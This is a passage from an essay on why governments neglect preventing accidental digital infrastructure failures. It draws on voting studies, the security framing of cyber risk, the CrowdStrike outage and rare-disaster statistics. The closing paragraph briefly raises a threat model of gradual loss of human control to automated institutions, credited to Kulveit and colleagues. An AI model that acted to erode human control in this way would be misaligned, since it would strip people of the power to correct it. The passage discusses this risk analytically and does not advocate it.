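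Sharing can sometimes benefit society. Large cloud companies can afford better engineers, so suppose the large one has only a 5 per cent chance of failing. The country's expected loss then falls to £10 million a year. The wholesalers still save £10 million on fees, and together they save another £1 million because they have fewer failures, so sharing is better overall by £1 million a year. A regulator would need fairly good figures to tell these cases apart, but UNDRR and its partners say that most studies of digital disruption count only the direct losses.

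The same incentives existed before the other crises. Banks took risks before 2008 and, as Renn says, taxpayers paid for "the reckless behavior of a few". US airlines paid for airport screening before September 2001 and often hired contractors whose staff earned little and soon left. A hospital that kept only a few days' supply of masks saved on storage, while its patients and staff bore much of the risk.

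Incentives also explain why companies took the millennium bug so seriously. A shop with faulty tills would lose its own sales, could not blame a supplier that everyone else used, and knew the date when the tills would fail.

But commercial incentives explain the behaviour of companies better than that of governments. When a factory pollutes a river, the harm to other people gives the government a reason to step in. After the 2008 financial crisis, bankers still wanted to make money, but governments changed the rules. To understand why governments have been slower to change the rules for shared digital suppliers, we also need to know what politicians gain from prevention.

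### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They used results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and records of disaster damage and federal spending. They distinguished relief, which was money spent after a disaster on things like payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, which was money spent beforehand on things like flood defences and emergency planning.

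For each election, they compared spending in a county over the previous three years with the county's vote for the president's party. They allowed for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election, and each county's vote in the previous election. Neither a county that always votes Republican nor a national recession would therefore distort the results.

If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

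Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it reduced later damage by about 0.1 per cent. That sounds tiny, but the damage was much larger than the spending:

| | Total | Effect of 1 per cent more preparedness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness spending over two election cycles | $670 million | Costs $6.7 million |
| Disaster damage in the following cycle | $47 billion | Saves $49.4 million |

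Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7 in a single election cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, but they wear out, and future savings are worth less than immediate ones. Allowing for wear and the lower value of later savings, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar at about $15. The next dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

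Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. Counties that had voted for the president's party in the previous election received more relief.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is of the shared kind, which may partly explain why voters don't reward it. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so the results do not suggest that voters simply forget. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones.

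The government did not choose the counties in these results at random, so an unmeasured factor could have affected both spending and votes. The results also cover only floods and storms in one country. A digital failure rarely leads to relief payments, so a president may not gain votes by responding to one either.

Experiencing a disaster does not seem to change people's minds about preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study which found that people oppose it because they lack information about its benefits, not because they lack experience of disasters. If that is right, politicians could win support for backup systems by explaining what they save. There is a hint of this in Healy and Malhotra's data. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave local communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million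 to prepare for disasters, and worked with residents and businesses to make the effort visible. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was about 1.9 points more favourable in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

Politicians' incentives fit the history of finance, terrorism and pandemics well. Governments did too little beforehand and a great deal afterwards, when voters could see the damage. Public concern can also fade after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The survey questions were different, but that is unlikely to explain the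 whole fall.

The policies voters reward cannot explain why governments pay more attention to attacks than to accidents, because voters are no more likely to notice a prevented cyberattack than a prevented faulty update. Healy and Malhotra point out that airport security is an exception to the general neglect of preparedness, perhaps because every passenger sees it. Airport guards are there to stop attackers, while the public does not see a spare transformer in a warehouse.

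### How digital risk became a security matter

In *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008), the Swiss political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty traced how American officials came to treat computer networks as a matter of national security. She argued that whether a threat gets onto the political agenda depends on how officials and experts describe it as well as on the technology.

In 1995 a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. The following year President Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure, which considered threats from both bombs and hackers. In the directive that followed in 1998, Clinton acknowledged that equipment failures, human error and bad weather could also disrupt infrastructure, but the national goal he set was to protect it only from "intentional acts".

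Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum observed in 2009 that warnings about cyberattacks rely heavily on the idea of a cascade, in which damage to a network spreads to finance, transport and public order. UNDRR and its partners now use much the same idea to warn about accidents. Security officials had already been using it for years, and had the agencies and budgets to respond.

A government that sees digital failure as a security problem will tend to assign it to people who look for attackers. They will ask who might attack a power station before they ask whether its staff can run it by hand. But the security framing has also helped with accidents. The American cybersecurity agency, which might not exist without the fear of hackers, published advice on repairing the affected computers during the CrowdStrike failure, even though no attack had caused it.

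Responsibility for accidents is also harder to assign. Power, telecommunications and health usually belong to different ministries, while private companies own most of the cables and data centres. In the heatwave scenario from UNDRR and its partners, there is no explosion or cyberattack to point to, so each organisation waits for another to declare a crisis.

Financial failures are easier to respond to, because a central bank can lend money to a failing bank within hours and a regulator can close it. But central banks and regulators did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and health ministries and the World Health Organization did not prevent the Covid pandemic. Having an institution in charge therefore seems to help governments respond once they are worried, but it does not ensure that they worry in time.

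After the CrowdStrike failure, much of the practical response came from companies. CrowdStrike changed how it tests and releases its files, and Microsoft began to change Windows so that security software could run outside the kernel. These changes could prevent a similar crash, but neither company is responsible for ensuring that a hospital can work without Windows.

### Whether there has simply been less harm

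Accidental digital failures and loss of control may get less attention simply because they have done less harm. None of the six large failures since 2022 caused more than a handful of known deaths. By comparison, ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, and criminals steal money online every day. Officials who spend more on stopping hackers than on preparing for solar storms may be responding sensibly to the evidence.

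This explanation fits the history of finance, terrorism and pandemics better than most others, since attention to each rose sharply after it did serious damage. It also does not require anyone to be irrational or self-interested. For common problems such as broken cables and faulty updates, past harm is a good guide to future harm, and moderate attention may be about right.

Attention does not follow harm very closely. The heatwave of 2003 killed more than 20 times as many people as the September 11 attacks but led to much less change. Governments spent heavily on the millennium bug before it had caused any serious harm, and members of Congress have proposed strict rules for advanced AI before it has caused a catastrophe. Experts now rank infectious diseases near the bottom of their list of risks for the next two years, only a few years after Covid killed millions.

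Officials may also not know how much harm an accidental failure has caused. Investigators count the victims of an attack partly because they want to punish someone, but most of the extra deaths during New York's 2003 blackout went uncounted until researchers looked for them years later.

Past harm is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one risk kills 500 people every year, while another has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000. The second kills 1,000 people a year on average, twice as many as the first. But there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will kill nobody in the next 50 years (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). A government that based its budget on past deaths would probably spend everything on the less deadly risk.

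UNDRR and its partners describe a scenario in which organisations ignore a warning of a solar storm. They attribute this to people managing risks on the basis of historical data, which contains only one major storm, in 1859, and they do not blame the organisations. Because the record is so limited, the lack of deaths so far is weak evidence that a severe storm would not kill 100,000 people, though this does not show that one would.

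Gradual loss of control is an even harder case, because there may never be a day when the harm becomes obvious. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments still had the power to tighten the rules on banks. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who waited for clear evidence that they had lost their influence over automated institutions would have much less power to respond.
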